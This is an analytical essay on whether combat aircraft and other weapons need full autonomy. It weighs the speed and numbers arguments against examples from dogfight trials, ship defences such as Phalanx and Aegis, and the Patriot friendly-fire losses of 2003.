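# Can combat aircraft and other military systems be fielded without full autonomy?

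## What full autonomy means, and the argument that it is unavoidable

A weapon system has full autonomy if it selects and attacks targets with no further human action once someone has activated it. A few weapons already work this way, chiefly guns and missiles that protect ships and bases from incoming fire. Most armed drones do not, because although they fly without a pilot aboard, a person decides when they fire. Since the early 2000s, several soldiers, engineers and philosophers have argued that this arrangement cannot last. They expect that some weapons, above all combat aircraft, will be effective only with full autonomy. They also expect armed robots to become too numerous for people to operate. If they are right, a state that insists on a human decision before each attack will have to accept worse weapons or do without.

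Whether full autonomy is avoidable depends largely on which tasks a machine has to do alone, and the word "autonomy" does not specify them. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, define it as the capacity to operate in the real world without external control, once someone has activated the machine, for extended periods and "at least in some areas of operation". The last phrase allows the Predator, an armed US Air Force drone, to count as partly autonomous because it navigates by itself, although a person decides on every missile. The report also mentions a proposal by Patrick Hew, an Australian defence researcher, to measure autonomy by how long a machine runs before it has to check back with a person. By that measure, a landmine has infinite autonomy and a fully remote-controlled robot has none. Lin and colleagues set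 the measure aside because the ethical risk comes from what a machine can choose. Time without contact does not show what an aircraft can choose either, since a drone could cross an ocean without one message from its crew and still be unable to fire on its own.

### The steps of an attack

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a truck-mounted missile launcher somewhere in a valley, and sends an uncrewed jet to do it.

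The attack begins with a search. A person can watch the video that the aircraft sends back, or software can scan the radar or camera data and mark whatever looks like a vehicle.

The next step is to identify the object, for example as a launcher or a fuel truck, and to determine whose it is. An analyst can judge this from the picture, and so can a program trained on many such pictures, though with some rate of error. Sometimes people settle the question of allegiance in advance. The SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed for the South Korean army, can detect a person in the Demilitarized Zone by starlight. According to Lin and colleagues, it does not have to tell friend from enemy because the army presumes that anyone who enters the zone is an enemy.

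The next decision is whether to attack this particular launcher. That depends on whether civilians are beside it and whether the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may open fire) allow the attack. A person can weigh these things on the spot, or a program can apply criteria that people wrote beforehand.

Weapon release is the decision to fire at the target, which is separate from flying the aircraft or aiming. Often the same person picks the target and releases the weapon within seconds, but a crew may also pick the launcher at noon and fire at ten past, once the road is clear. SWORDS, a small tracked robot that carried a machine gun in Iraq, could drive itself towards a position by satellite navigation, while a soldier at a safe distance fired the gun. A soldier can also fire the SGR-A1, or it can fire in an automatic mode.

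An operator can guide a missile by sending commands through a wire or by holding a laser spot on the target until impact. Alternatively, the missile can find the target with its own sensor and home in on it. Terminal guidance is onboard steering in the last part of an attack, and it often takes over after the radio link has failed.

Designers can automate any one of these steps and leave the rest to a person. They can also automate nearly all of them, as they did with Phalanx, a ship's gun that searches for incoming missiles, evaluates the threat and fires by itself.

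### Who flies and who decides

A person can keep the decision to fire whether an aircraft is under remote piloting, flight autonomy or mission autonomy. Under remote piloting, a person flies the aircraft continuously over a radio or satellite link. With flight autonomy, software keeps the aircraft flying, navigates, takes off and lands. With mission autonomy, software also turns an order such as "patrol here" into tactics, manoeuvres and use of sensors. Lin and colleagues report that in 2008 the Predator and the larger Reaper could already navigate to a set of coordinates by themselves, while an operator in Nevada or Germany made the final decision to release the missiles.

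Official usage has sometimes blurred this. Jeffrey Caton's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a paper for the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, cites a Defense Department rule that an aircraft cannot be both autonomous and under remote control. Caton points out that an aircraft fits neither category when it flies on autopilot while its operator controls the sensor from the ground. He treats autonomy as a relationship between a system and its operator that can differ between subsystems and change during a mission.

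The usual shorthand for human control of the attack itself is the "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before the system can carry it out. With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system attacks without supervision. A person on the loop can stop an attack only if there is enough time to intervene. Lin and colleagues ask how long a robot would have to wait before firing so that a supervisor could override its decision, and they observe that a switch that disables a robot helps only after something has gone wrong.

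The US Defense Department sorts weapons by who selects the target. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which also sets requirements for human judgement, uses these categories:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator.
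- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system whose operators can step in and halt an attack. (Caton's paper for the Strategic Studies Institute has the older name, "human-supervised".)

A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person selected its target. A missile that finds its own way to a ship an officer picked is semi-autonomous, even if nobody can call it back after launch, and so is a weapon assigned to one particular formation of tanks. A weapon ordered to attack any tank in a valley before midnight is autonomous, because the machine has to select the tanks. An operator-supervised weapon is also autonomous, because the person who can stop its attack has not chosen the target. Full autonomy therefore includes weapons with a human on the loop, who can stop an attack, as well as weapons with a human out of it.

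### The argument in premises

People often run two arguments for full autonomy together. The effectiveness argument is about what a single machine can do:

1. Some weapons, combat aircraft above all, fight where events move faster than a person can react, or where no radio link to a person survives.
2. Under those conditions a weapon that has to wait for a person loses to a weapon that does not.
3. A weapon that does not have to wait for a person is one that selects and attacks targets by itself.
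4. So these weapons are effective only with full autonomy.

The numbers argument is about the ratio of machines to people:

1. Armed robots will become so plentiful that they far outnumber the people available to operate them.
2. One person can operate only a limited number of robots at once (researchers call this number fan-out).
3. A robot that nobody has time to operate is useless unless it selects and attacks targets by itself.
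4. So most armed robots will need full autonomy.

The effectiveness argument and the numbers argument can fail independently, because different facts would defeat them. More operators would not weaken the effectiveness argument, since even a person who watches a single aircraft all day may be too slow or cut off from it. But more operators would directly weaken the numbers argument, as would software that reduces how much attention each robot needs.

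### Early versions

Both arguments were present at the start. Thomas Adams argued in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), published in the US Army War College's quarterly *Parameters*, that weapons would become too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. Their speed supports the effectiveness argument, and their number supports the numbers argument. Their small size presumably supports the numbers argument too, since small machines are easier to build and carry in quantity.

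Lin and colleagues base their argument mainly on speed. In 2008 they wrote that one of the few near-certainties about military robots is that keeping a person in the decision-making loop "is going to seriously degrade battle efficiency soon", but they gave no measurement at that point in the text. They also said militaries should field such robots only after extensive testing has shown that the machines' mistakes are, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's.

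Their argument about aircraft is narrower. They argue that aircraft move so fast that humans have too little time to think before a decision is needed. This follows several questions about an uncrewed aircraft on a mission: what evasive action it should take, whether it may destroy a friendly aircraft to get home safely, who prevails when air and ground robots disagree, and who commands when some of the aircraft have pilots. Only the question about the friendly aircraft concerns opening fire, and there the aircraft would be defending itself. Nothing in the passage shows that choosing a ground target, for example, has to happen as quickly.

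Their best-known point concerns monitoring. If soldiers must monitor what each robot does as it does it, this may limit the effectiveness for which engineers built the robot in the first place. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, repeat this almost word for word. The phrase "each robot" makes it sound like a complaint about headcount. But the reason they give is that robots can act more quickly than people and with better information, which would hold for one robot as much as for a thousand. (They also write "may", where later advocates tend to write "must".)

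The 2008 report describes the difficulty with groups of robots as how to organise them. Nobody yet knew whether such groups should follow a military hierarchy, split into semi-independent sub-groups or have no central control. Lin and colleagues add that robots in a team may need a chain of command among themselves, and that greater complexity leaves more room for fatal errors. If anything, this is a reason for caution about large groups, and it does not show that there will be too few people to run them.

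### Speed and numbers together

Robert J. Marks, a specialist in swarm intelligence at Baylor University, combined the two arguments. A swarm is a group of many robots that coordinate among themselves and take orders as a group. Marks presented his argument in a book, *The Case for Killer Robots*, which Mind Matters, the news site of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, discussed in *Marks: We Can't Do Without Autonomous Killer Robots in Combat* (2021). When two swarms of drones fight, he argues, each drone has to react within milliseconds, which a person cannot do for one drone, let alone hundreds. He compares the fight to a duel in the Old West, where the faster draw wins, and then to a fight between two teams of gunfighters. The side that observes, orients, decides and acts faster (strategists call this cycle the OODA loop) shoots first.

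The combination is weaker than it looks. The hundreds of drones matter only if a person is quick enough to handle one, and in that case the argument no longer depends on milliseconds. The duel is also an odd comparison, because each gunfighter already knows whom he has come to shoot, so it leaves out the step of identifying the enemy. Two swarms alone in an empty sky might come close to that, but a swarm over a town would not. Marks's own wording is milder than the headline. He writes that autonomous operation "can be appropriate". He accepts that these weapons are dangerous, and says the danger lies in whether a weapon does what its designers intended and nothing more.

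The same article also cites two items from a *Wired* report by Will Knight that concern numbers rather than speed. In August 2020, several dozen military drones and tank-like robots took part in an exercise south of Seattle in which they had to find terrorists hiding among buildings. No operator could watch all of them closely, so they had instructions to find enemy combatants and eliminate them when necessary. General John Murray, who led the US Army Futures Command, later asked an audience at the US Military Academy whether a person could pick out which targets to engage and then make 100 individual decisions, and whether a human in the loop was even necessary. Both items illustrate the argument that there can be too many machines and decisions for a human to approve each attack. They are weak evidence for it, because Murray only raised questions, and the organisers' decision to let the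 robots attack does not establish that no arrangement with human approval would have worked.

### Flying and choosing

Murray at least asked about the right step, the choice of targets. Many versions of the argument use a claim about flying to support a conclusion about killing. Lin and colleagues come close to this when they write, in a single sentence, that computers can fly under gravitational forces that people cannot bear and may plausibly soon make better targeting decisions as well. The human body's tolerance for a hard turn has no bearing on who should pick the target. They also argue separately that a robot close to the scene could notice what has changed between the moment a distant operator pulls the trigger and the moment the weapon fires. That is a reason to let the machine call off an attack that a person has ordered, but letting it begin one is a larger step.

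The word "unmanned" causes similar confusion because it covers both remotely controlled and autonomous systems. Congress required in 2000 that a third of operational deep-strike aircraft be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Lin and colleagues list these deadlines among the pressures towards military robots, including autonomous ones. But remotely piloted aircraft would also have counted towards the quota.

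When a missile comes up at the jet over the valley, the jet has a few seconds to turn. Nobody can reliably fly that turn from another continent because of the satellite link's delay, so the case for flight autonomy is strong. But the crew may have decided whether to attack the launcher ten minutes earlier, or could still decide ten minutes later. An argument for full autonomy has to show that the choice of target also comes too quickly for a person to make, comes when the link is dead, or comes too often.

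## Reaction time in air combat

A fighter aircraft needs quick reactions for steering and for shooting, but the time available for each can be very different. In a close dogfight, a person steering from another continent is too slow. There is often more time to decide whether to shoot, especially in combat beyond visual range, where aircraft fight with radar and missiles and are too far apart for the pilots to see each other.

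### Flying a fighter over a satellite link

Suppose a pilot on the ground controls an uncrewed fighter via a geostationary satellite, which stays about 36,000 km above one point on the equator. The picture from the aircraft's camera travels up to the satellite and back down, a trip of at least 72,000 km. At the speed of light, that takes about a quarter of a second. The pilot's command takes another quarter of a second to reach the aircraft.

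The pilot also has to react. Byrnes (2014), in *Nightfall*, an article in the US Air Force's *Air & Space Power Journal*, puts the average human reaction to a simple stimulus at 200 to 300 milliseconds. So even with perfect equipment, about three-quarters of a second passes between an event in front of the aircraft and the aircraft's response. Real equipment adds to this, because computers have to compress and encrypt the video, pass it through ground stations and unpack it. If all the processing takes between a quarter of a second and one and a quarter seconds, the total delay is one to two seconds. Some links are worse. Pietrucha (2015), in *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That*, gives a lag of up to three seconds for remotely piloted aircraft. (He was an Air Force colonel with 156 combat missions in fighters.)

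Now suppose the opponent flies at 250 metres a second and can turn at 20 degrees a second. That is a circle with a radius of about 720 metres, and it presses the pilot into the seat at about nine times normal weight, close to the limit of what a trained person can bear. The opponent starts this turn just after the camera has sent a picture. By the time the uncrewed fighter responds, the opponent has moved as follows:

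| Delay | Distance flown | Change of heading | Distance from where straight flight would have taken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s (a pilot in the cockpit) | 63 m | 5° | 3 m |
| 1 s | 250 m | 20° | 43 m |
| 2 s | 500 m | 40° | 170 m |
| 3 s | 750 m | 60° | 380 m |

The last column matters most for a gun. It is about half the sideways acceleration, 87 metres per second squared, multiplied by the square of the delay. An F-16 is about 15 metres long, so a burst aimed at the expected position misses by nearly three aircraft lengths after a one-second delay and by more than ten after two seconds.

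Software can reduce the error by assuming that the opponent will keep turning the same way, but that fails as soon as the opponent reverses the turn. The delay also makes the pilot's own aircraft hard to steer, since the pilot sees the effect of each correction only after beginning the next one. In a close fight, then, a person or software aboard the aircraft has to fly it.

### A controller 50 km away

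The signal delay is much shorter if the controller sits in another fighter 50 km away and uses a direct radio link instead of a satellite. The signal takes about 0.17 milliseconds to arrive, during which the uncrewed jet moves four centimetres. Radios and computers still add some delay, but a controller who gives the jet undivided attention is not much slower to react than a pilot in the cockpit.

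A fighter pilot can rarely give an uncrewed jet their full attention. If the pilot spends five seconds on their own radar, the uncrewed jet covers 1,250 metres and could turn through 100 degrees, so nobody can reliably dogfight with both aircraft at once. But a pilot can give an order that stays valid for half a minute, such as "attack that aircraft", and leave the manoeuvring to software. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed an uncrewed jet this way, giving broad instructions that its software converted into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

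A nearby person can also decide about an attack very quickly. Pietrucha describes two F-15E fighters that went to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia on 17 April 1999. One launched an AGM-130, a bomb with an infrared camera in its nose, which the weapons officer in the launching aircraft steers remotely. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and the crew saw a tower. They realised it was a church. Three seconds before impact the officer steered the bomb into an empty field. When the crews reviewed the tape, they could not positively identify a radar.

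Pietrucha tells the story to show how much judgement aircrew can exercise in nine seconds, and it is good evidence for that. It also shows why delay matters. Over a link with a total lag of three seconds, the same crew deciding at the same pace would have sent a command that arrived as the bomb hit. The person who called off the attack was not aboard the weapon, so a short radio link was enough, provided that someone was watching.

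### How much time there is beyond visual range

Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 300 metres a second, close at 600 metres a second. If a pilot detects the other aircraft at 80 km and wants to fire by the time they are 40 km apart, the pilot has about 67 seconds (40,000 m ÷ 600 m/s). A two-second satellite delay, which makes a gunfight hopeless for a remote pilot, takes up only 3 per cent of that time and barely affects the decision to fire.

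In those 67 seconds a person can look at the radar track, compare it with known flight plans, ask other crews whether they have anyone in the area, and approve or refuse the attack. A controller could also approve the attack early, by selecting the aircraft when it is 60 km away and letting software choose the best moment to launch. That attack would still be semi-autonomous, because a person picked the target.

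Several things can shorten the time:

- Late detection. If a stealthy opponent shows up on radar only at 50 km, 17 seconds remain before the aircraft are 40 km apart.
- Higher speed. At a closing speed of 900 metres a second, the 67 seconds shrink to 44.
- An enemy who fires first. Suppose the enemy launches at 60 km and the missile averages 1,000 metres a second. If the target keeps flying towards it at 300 metres a second, it arrives in about 46 seconds. The target will probably have to turn away well before that, and may lose its own chance to shoot.
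- Slow identification. If the rules require someone to see the other aircraft before firing, the aircraft may come within range of the enemy's missiles before anyone can approve a shot.
- Several targets. Eight aircraft that need separate decisions leave about eight seconds for each.

A jammed radio link can remove the person's share of the time altogether, which is a separate problem from speed.

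A fight that starts at long range may still end as a dogfight if both sides survive the missiles. By then a person has had a chance to approve an attack on that opponent, and the software only has to fly and aim. Approval is harder when a previously undetected aircraft appears from behind a mountain 5 km away. At 600 metres a second, it arrives in about eight seconds. A controller who happens to be looking could decide in that time, as the crew over Serbia did, but one who is busy elsewhere could not. The argument that speed requires full autonomy is strongest for these close surprise encounters, which are a small part of what combat aircraft do.

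### What officers made of this in 2014 and 2015

Byrnes, then an Air Force captain, made the most ambitious case for machine pilots. He imagined FQ-X, a small, stealthy uncrewed fighter designed to close to gun range. Its cameras and software would pick out a particular spot on the enemy aircraft, and it would fire an explosive round into the first compressor stage of the engine. Byrnes based his argument on the OODA loop, as Marks later did. He thought machines would do each step better than people and could make millions of corrections in the quarter of a second a person needs to react. He concluded that no human pilot could logically win a direct contest with such a machine.

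His evidence for this was thin at the time. He relied on a 2008 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which software learned basic fighter manoeuvres and flew them in a laboratory. The flight path he reproduces from it is only a few metres across. The experiment was reasonable evidence that software could learn to manoeuvre, but its conditions were very different from those of a fighter flying at 250 metres a second.

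Byrnes's proposal is more careful than the view often associated with him, that fighters need full autonomy. His proposed aircraft, the FQ-X, fires "with clearance to engage". He suggests dividing an engagement into searching, stalking, closure, capture and kill, with a set level of autonomy for each phase. The aircraft would contact its operator when the moral question outweighs the tactical risk. Alternatively, it could fire freely at uncrewed aircraft but need an operator's consent before taking a human life.

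This is difficult because Byrnes also wants the aircraft to be able to switch off its data link to avoid detection, and it cannot request consent with the link off. Even with the link on, it could not wait for an answer by satellite during the kill phase, when a two-second delay puts the target 170 metres from where the gun was pointing. A human would have to give consent earlier, probably during the stalking phase, for one identified aircraft. Software would then fly the fight and choose when to fire. This keeps a human in the loop and gives up very little of the speed Byrnes wanted.

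In *Nightfall and the Cloud*, a reply to Byrnes in the same journal, Air Force major Kreuzer (2015) agreed that the basics of air-to-air combat are largely algorithmic. Junior pilots learn textbook manoeuvres, and a program could conceivably do much the same. He doubted that it could learn and adapt as Byrnes hoped, because the MIT software worked within assumptions that its programmers had fixed beforehand. He also pointed out that since the 1940s, experts and amateurs had kept predicting that human-level artificial intelligence was about a generation away.

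Tests over the next decade showed that Kreuzer was too cautious about learning in dogfights. His point about weapons has held up better. He wrote that existing drones automated routine flying, and that automating weapon release is harder for technical, legal and moral reasons. He also argued that early in a war against a strong enemy, the threat to aircraft is high and military targets are relatively easy to tell from others, especially in the air. Later, the threat in the air falls and the remaining targets on the ground are harder to tell from civilians. He therefore expected semi-autonomous jets to be most useful early in a war and remotely piloted aircraft later.

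If Kreuzer is right, commanders have the least time in air-to-air combat, where identification is easiest. That helps the case for giving the machine more freedom there. But identification can still fail. Byrnes himself recalls the Black Hawk incident of 1994, in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, even though several skilled crews were watching the airspace.

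Pietrucha started from nearly the same premise as the advocates of full autonomy but concluded that air forces should keep people in the cockpit. He divided uncrewed aircraft into remotely piloted ones, such as the Predator, and autonomous ones, such as the Tomahawk cruise missile. He argued that a remote pilot with a three-second lag is no use in combat, so an uncrewed replacement for the fighter would have to be fully autonomous, which he called "a showstopper for the foreseeable future".

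He used "full autonomy" to mean a machine that can do everything an aircrew does. It would have to fly with faulty instruments, change the plan in the air and shoot at the right target for the right reasons. His favourite example is an attack on the North Vietnamese airfield at Phuc Yen in 1968. An F-4 Phantom was a minute from the target when ground fire took off part of its left wing and stopped an engine. The aircraft slowed from 600 knots to 180, which was too slow for its cluster bombs to work properly. The two crewmen dropped the left wing's weapons and fuel tanks on one bomber, circled under fire, and dropped most of what remained on another from 40 feet. They disabled both bombers.

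It is hard to imagine anyone programming that in advance, but the story is about improvisation and courage and has little to do with reaction time. A machine that is bad at improvising could still select and attack targets by itself, which is all that full autonomy means in the narrower sense. Pietrucha gives strong reasons to doubt that such a machine would be a good fighter, and weaker ones for thinking that an uncrewed fighter needs to select and attack targets by itself.

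Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, disputed that assumption in *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future*, published in War on the Rocks soon after Pietrucha's article appeared there. He argued that "full autonomy" is a mirage and that even human pilots lack it, because training, rules of engagement and their commander's intent constrain them. In his view, an uncrewed aircraft needs only enough autonomy to do a useful task under realistic conditions, and people can do the rest over a radio link. Software would find and track possible targets and send pictures to a pilot, who would make the final decision. Scharre also expected direct links to nearby aircraft to reduce the delay, which he attributed to relaying signals through several satellites and ground stations.

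This describes the choice better, because Pietrucha's two categories leave out an aircraft that flies itself but refers targeting decisions to a person. In his own story of the church, a person in another aircraft controls the weapon.

Scharre, however, overstates how quickly a low-bandwidth connection could send images. He shows a 12-kilobyte picture of vehicles from an F-15 strike and says a connection like a 56K modem could carry two such frames a second. But a 56K modem carries 56 kilobits, or 7 kilobytes, a second, so one picture would take about 1.7 seconds. Sending two a second would require nearly 200 kilobits a second. His 15-kilobyte picture of the church would take just over two seconds, which is adequate if there is a minute to decide but uncomfortably long if there are only nine seconds.

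Air Force officials were more optimistic than Pietrucha. *The Autonomy Question* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2014) reports that they expected artificial intelligence to enable the complex decisions needed for full autonomy sometime in the decade after 2015. A 2009 Air Force plan had projected automatic target engagement between 2015 and 2025. Tests in those years mostly concerned flying.

### Dogfights in simulation and in the air

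The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds much of the US military's experimental technology, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Eight teams had written software to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one gunfights. Heron Systems, a small company, won the tournament. Its software then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot five fights to none. The pilot sat in a simulator and wore a virtual-reality headset.

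The setting favoured the machine. The simulator gave the software the exact position and movement of its opponent, so it needed no radar or camera. The only other aircraft was always the enemy, so neither side had to identify a target. Heron's software also took head-on gun shots, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the danger of collision. Two jets flying towards each other at 250 metres a second each cover the last kilometre between them in two seconds, so fast, precise aiming is a large advantage. The result supports Byrnes on flying and aiming, but it is not evidence about identification.

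DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme then moved the software to a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* recounts that in 2023 it flew mock dogfights within visual range against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over. When DARPA made the fights public in April 2024, it said the aircraft had come within 2,000 feet of each other, nose to nose, at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was the closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in a little over one second, too little time for a remote pilot on a satellite link to react.

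The flights are good evidence that software can fly a fighter in a close fight without hitting the other aircraft. They don't show whether it beats a good pilot in real flight, because DARPA did not publish who won. The aircraft also carried no live weapons, so crews could discuss a mock gun run that went wrong, and designers could learn from a mistake that would otherwise have killed someone.

In later tests, in April 2026, the X-62A carried a real sensor, the Legion Pod, made by the American manufacturer Lockheed Martin, which uses infrared to detect and track other aircraft by their heat. The software used its data to steer towards a crewed T-38 jet. Lockheed reported 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to El Cronista. These flights fill part of the gap left by AlphaDogfight, because the software had to rely on what a sensor on the aircraft could detect. However, the T-38 was the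 designated target, and following a known aircraft is much easier than finding out which of several aircraft is hostile.

### The move to longer ranges

By September 2026, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, and air combat beyond visual range was the next step, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022) had already reported the launch of DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme to produce software for several aircraft fighting together at long range, in attack and defence. The plan was to test the software on crewed F-16s and then transfer it to drones.

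The test aircraft come from a joint programme of DARPA and the Air Force, the Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model (VENOM). They are ordinary F-16s with an added kit, unlike the one-of-a-kind X-62A. DARPA (2026) announced in July that software had flown one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can move between human and software control with a switch. The flight came two years after the modifications began (D'Urso, 2026, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*). DARPA plans to go from flying single aircraft to flying several at once (Shephard, *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*).

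DARPA calls these flights "human-on-the-loop" tests, while *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) describes a "human-in-the-loop" environment. Both phrases refer here to the pilot who can take back the controls, so neither specifies who would approve an attack.

Saab, the Swedish manufacturer, has also flown its own software on a Gripen E fighter in scenarios beyond visual range, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. The company trained the software in simulation and then let it control the aircraft in flight. Saab expects such software either to help a pilot in the cockpit or to fly an uncrewed aircraft alongside. These are Saab's own claims, and even if the software can fly these scenarios, that does not show it could be trusted to pick the target.

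Fast reactions give software less of an advantage at long range, where the main difficulty is working out what is there from sensors that may give conflicting readings, against an enemy who is trying to mislead them. DARPA's programme description, *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements*, lists problems that earlier research had avoided: fully integrated sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions and models that account for uncertainty. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme until July 2026, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat software would perform and how far people could trust it in the confusion of war. At long range a person may have a minute to help with these problems, and DARPA expects pilots to command the teams of uncrewed aircraft that come out of this work.

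## Defensive weapons that already fire automatically

Warships have to expect surprise attacks at close range, which fighters rarely face. Anti-ship missiles can fly a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides them from the ship's radar until about a minute before impact. Many navies therefore have guns or missile launchers that can fire without human approval, and some armies have air defences that can do the same. These weapons are the best evidence that full autonomy is sometimes necessary.

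### How long a ship has

Suppose a ship's radar sits 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly around the Earth, so the radar can first detect the missile at a distance of about 4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 km. The missile covers that distance in 92 seconds at 300 metres a second, just under the speed of sound, and in 31 seconds at 900 metres a second.

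The crew cannot use all of this time. Say the radar and its computer take eight seconds to confirm the echo, work out its course and classify it as a missile. Say also that the ship's own interceptor averages 800 metres a second and has to hit the missile at least 5 km away. The interceptor needs about six seconds to get there, and the attacker keeps coming during those six seconds. With these assumed but plausible figures, the time left for a person is as follows:

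| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 92 s | 31 s |
| Distance of the missile when the interceptor must launch | 6.9 km | 10.6 km |
| Time from horizon to that point | 69 s | 19 s |
| Time left after tracking and classification | 61 s | 11 s |
| Time left for each missile if four arrive together | 15 s | under 3 s |

An officer has time to check for friendly aircraft before approving an attack on one slow missile. The fast missile leaves eleven seconds, which is enough to press a button but leaves little time for checking, and nobody can make four considered decisions that quickly. The crew also has no time for a second try, because allowing three seconds to see whether the first interceptor had hit would mean launching it before the missile came over the horizon.

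A higher radar gives people much more time. From an aircraft at 3,000 metres, a radar could detect the same missile about 235 km away, giving 13 minutes' warning of the slow missile and more than four minutes' warning of the fast one. But the aircraft has to be in the air and able to send the ship what it detects. A ship on its own needs automatic fire against fast missiles or several at once.

### Phalanx, Aegis and vehicle protection

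Phalanx is the last defence, a 20 mm gun with its own radars and an effective range of about 1.5 km. A slow missile crosses that distance in five seconds and a fast one in less than two. The American Security Project's *Hyperwar* notes that the gun fires independently in autonomous mode. In manual mode it still finds and assesses the target but waits for someone to press the fire button. The crew chooses the mode beforehand, and an operator can still order the gun to hold fire in autonomous mode. But with five seconds or less to act, the important human decision is whether to switch on autonomous mode at all, given who else is nearby.

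That decision can go wrong even at sea. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an incoming missile. Some of the rounds hit the Missouri.

Aegis, the US Navy's system for linking a ship's radars to its longer-range missiles, gives the crew finer control. Before an engagement, they write rules about which contacts count as threats, based on factors such as speed, height, course and distance. The settings range from manual operation to Auto-Special, in which the ship launches missiles at any contact that fits the rules. A captain can restrict Auto-Special to fast, low objects heading for the ship and leave everything else to people. The crew can cancel a single engagement or block all launches with a switch.

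Protection systems for armoured vehicles have even less time to react. Trophy, an Israeli system fitted to Merkava tanks, detects an incoming rocket by radar and fires a burst of metal pellets at it. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away at 300 metres a second arrives in a third of a second, barely longer than a person needs to react to a simple stimulus. The crew can therefore only decide in advance whether to turn the system on, and infantry beside the tank need to know when it is on. The target is at least easy to identify, since nothing else flies at a tank at that speed.

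### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot is a ground-based US Army system that shoots down aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. It has two operating modes, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each attack. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so it has full autonomy. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

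Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where far more air traffic makes its task harder. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an attack. Early studies found that the software could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and in its first guidance the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

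In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode because intercepting Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles involved too many steps in too little time for a person to take part in each one. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no losses, and the Army came home with great confidence in the system. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against that confidence, but by his account it had no effect.

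### The losses of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crewmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, explains that the software misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent.

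The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and could have found out very little in that time. Their screen showed the Tornado as a missile coming straight at them. The radar sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. Investigators thought the most likely reason was a power failure in the Tornado's IFF equipment, of which its crew had no warning. A simpler IFF code that all coalition aircraft used might have helped, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it contacted headquarters through a radio relay to another battery. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified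 it.

According to the inquiry, the crew launched the missile, so the machine did not simply fire by itself. But the main question was what the object was, and the software had already classified it. The Army had trained the crew to trust the software.

The second loss, on 2 April, came closer to being literally automatic. After the Tornado loss, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that crews could check again before anything fired, but left the batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them to prepare, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker to find the ballistic missile, but found a US Navy F/A-18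 instead and killed its pilot.

Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the official investigation held operators at two Patriot batteries responsible. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the attack after launch. Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He seems right about the director, since the safeguard depended on someone remembering, during an apparent missile attack, that "ready" now meant "fire".

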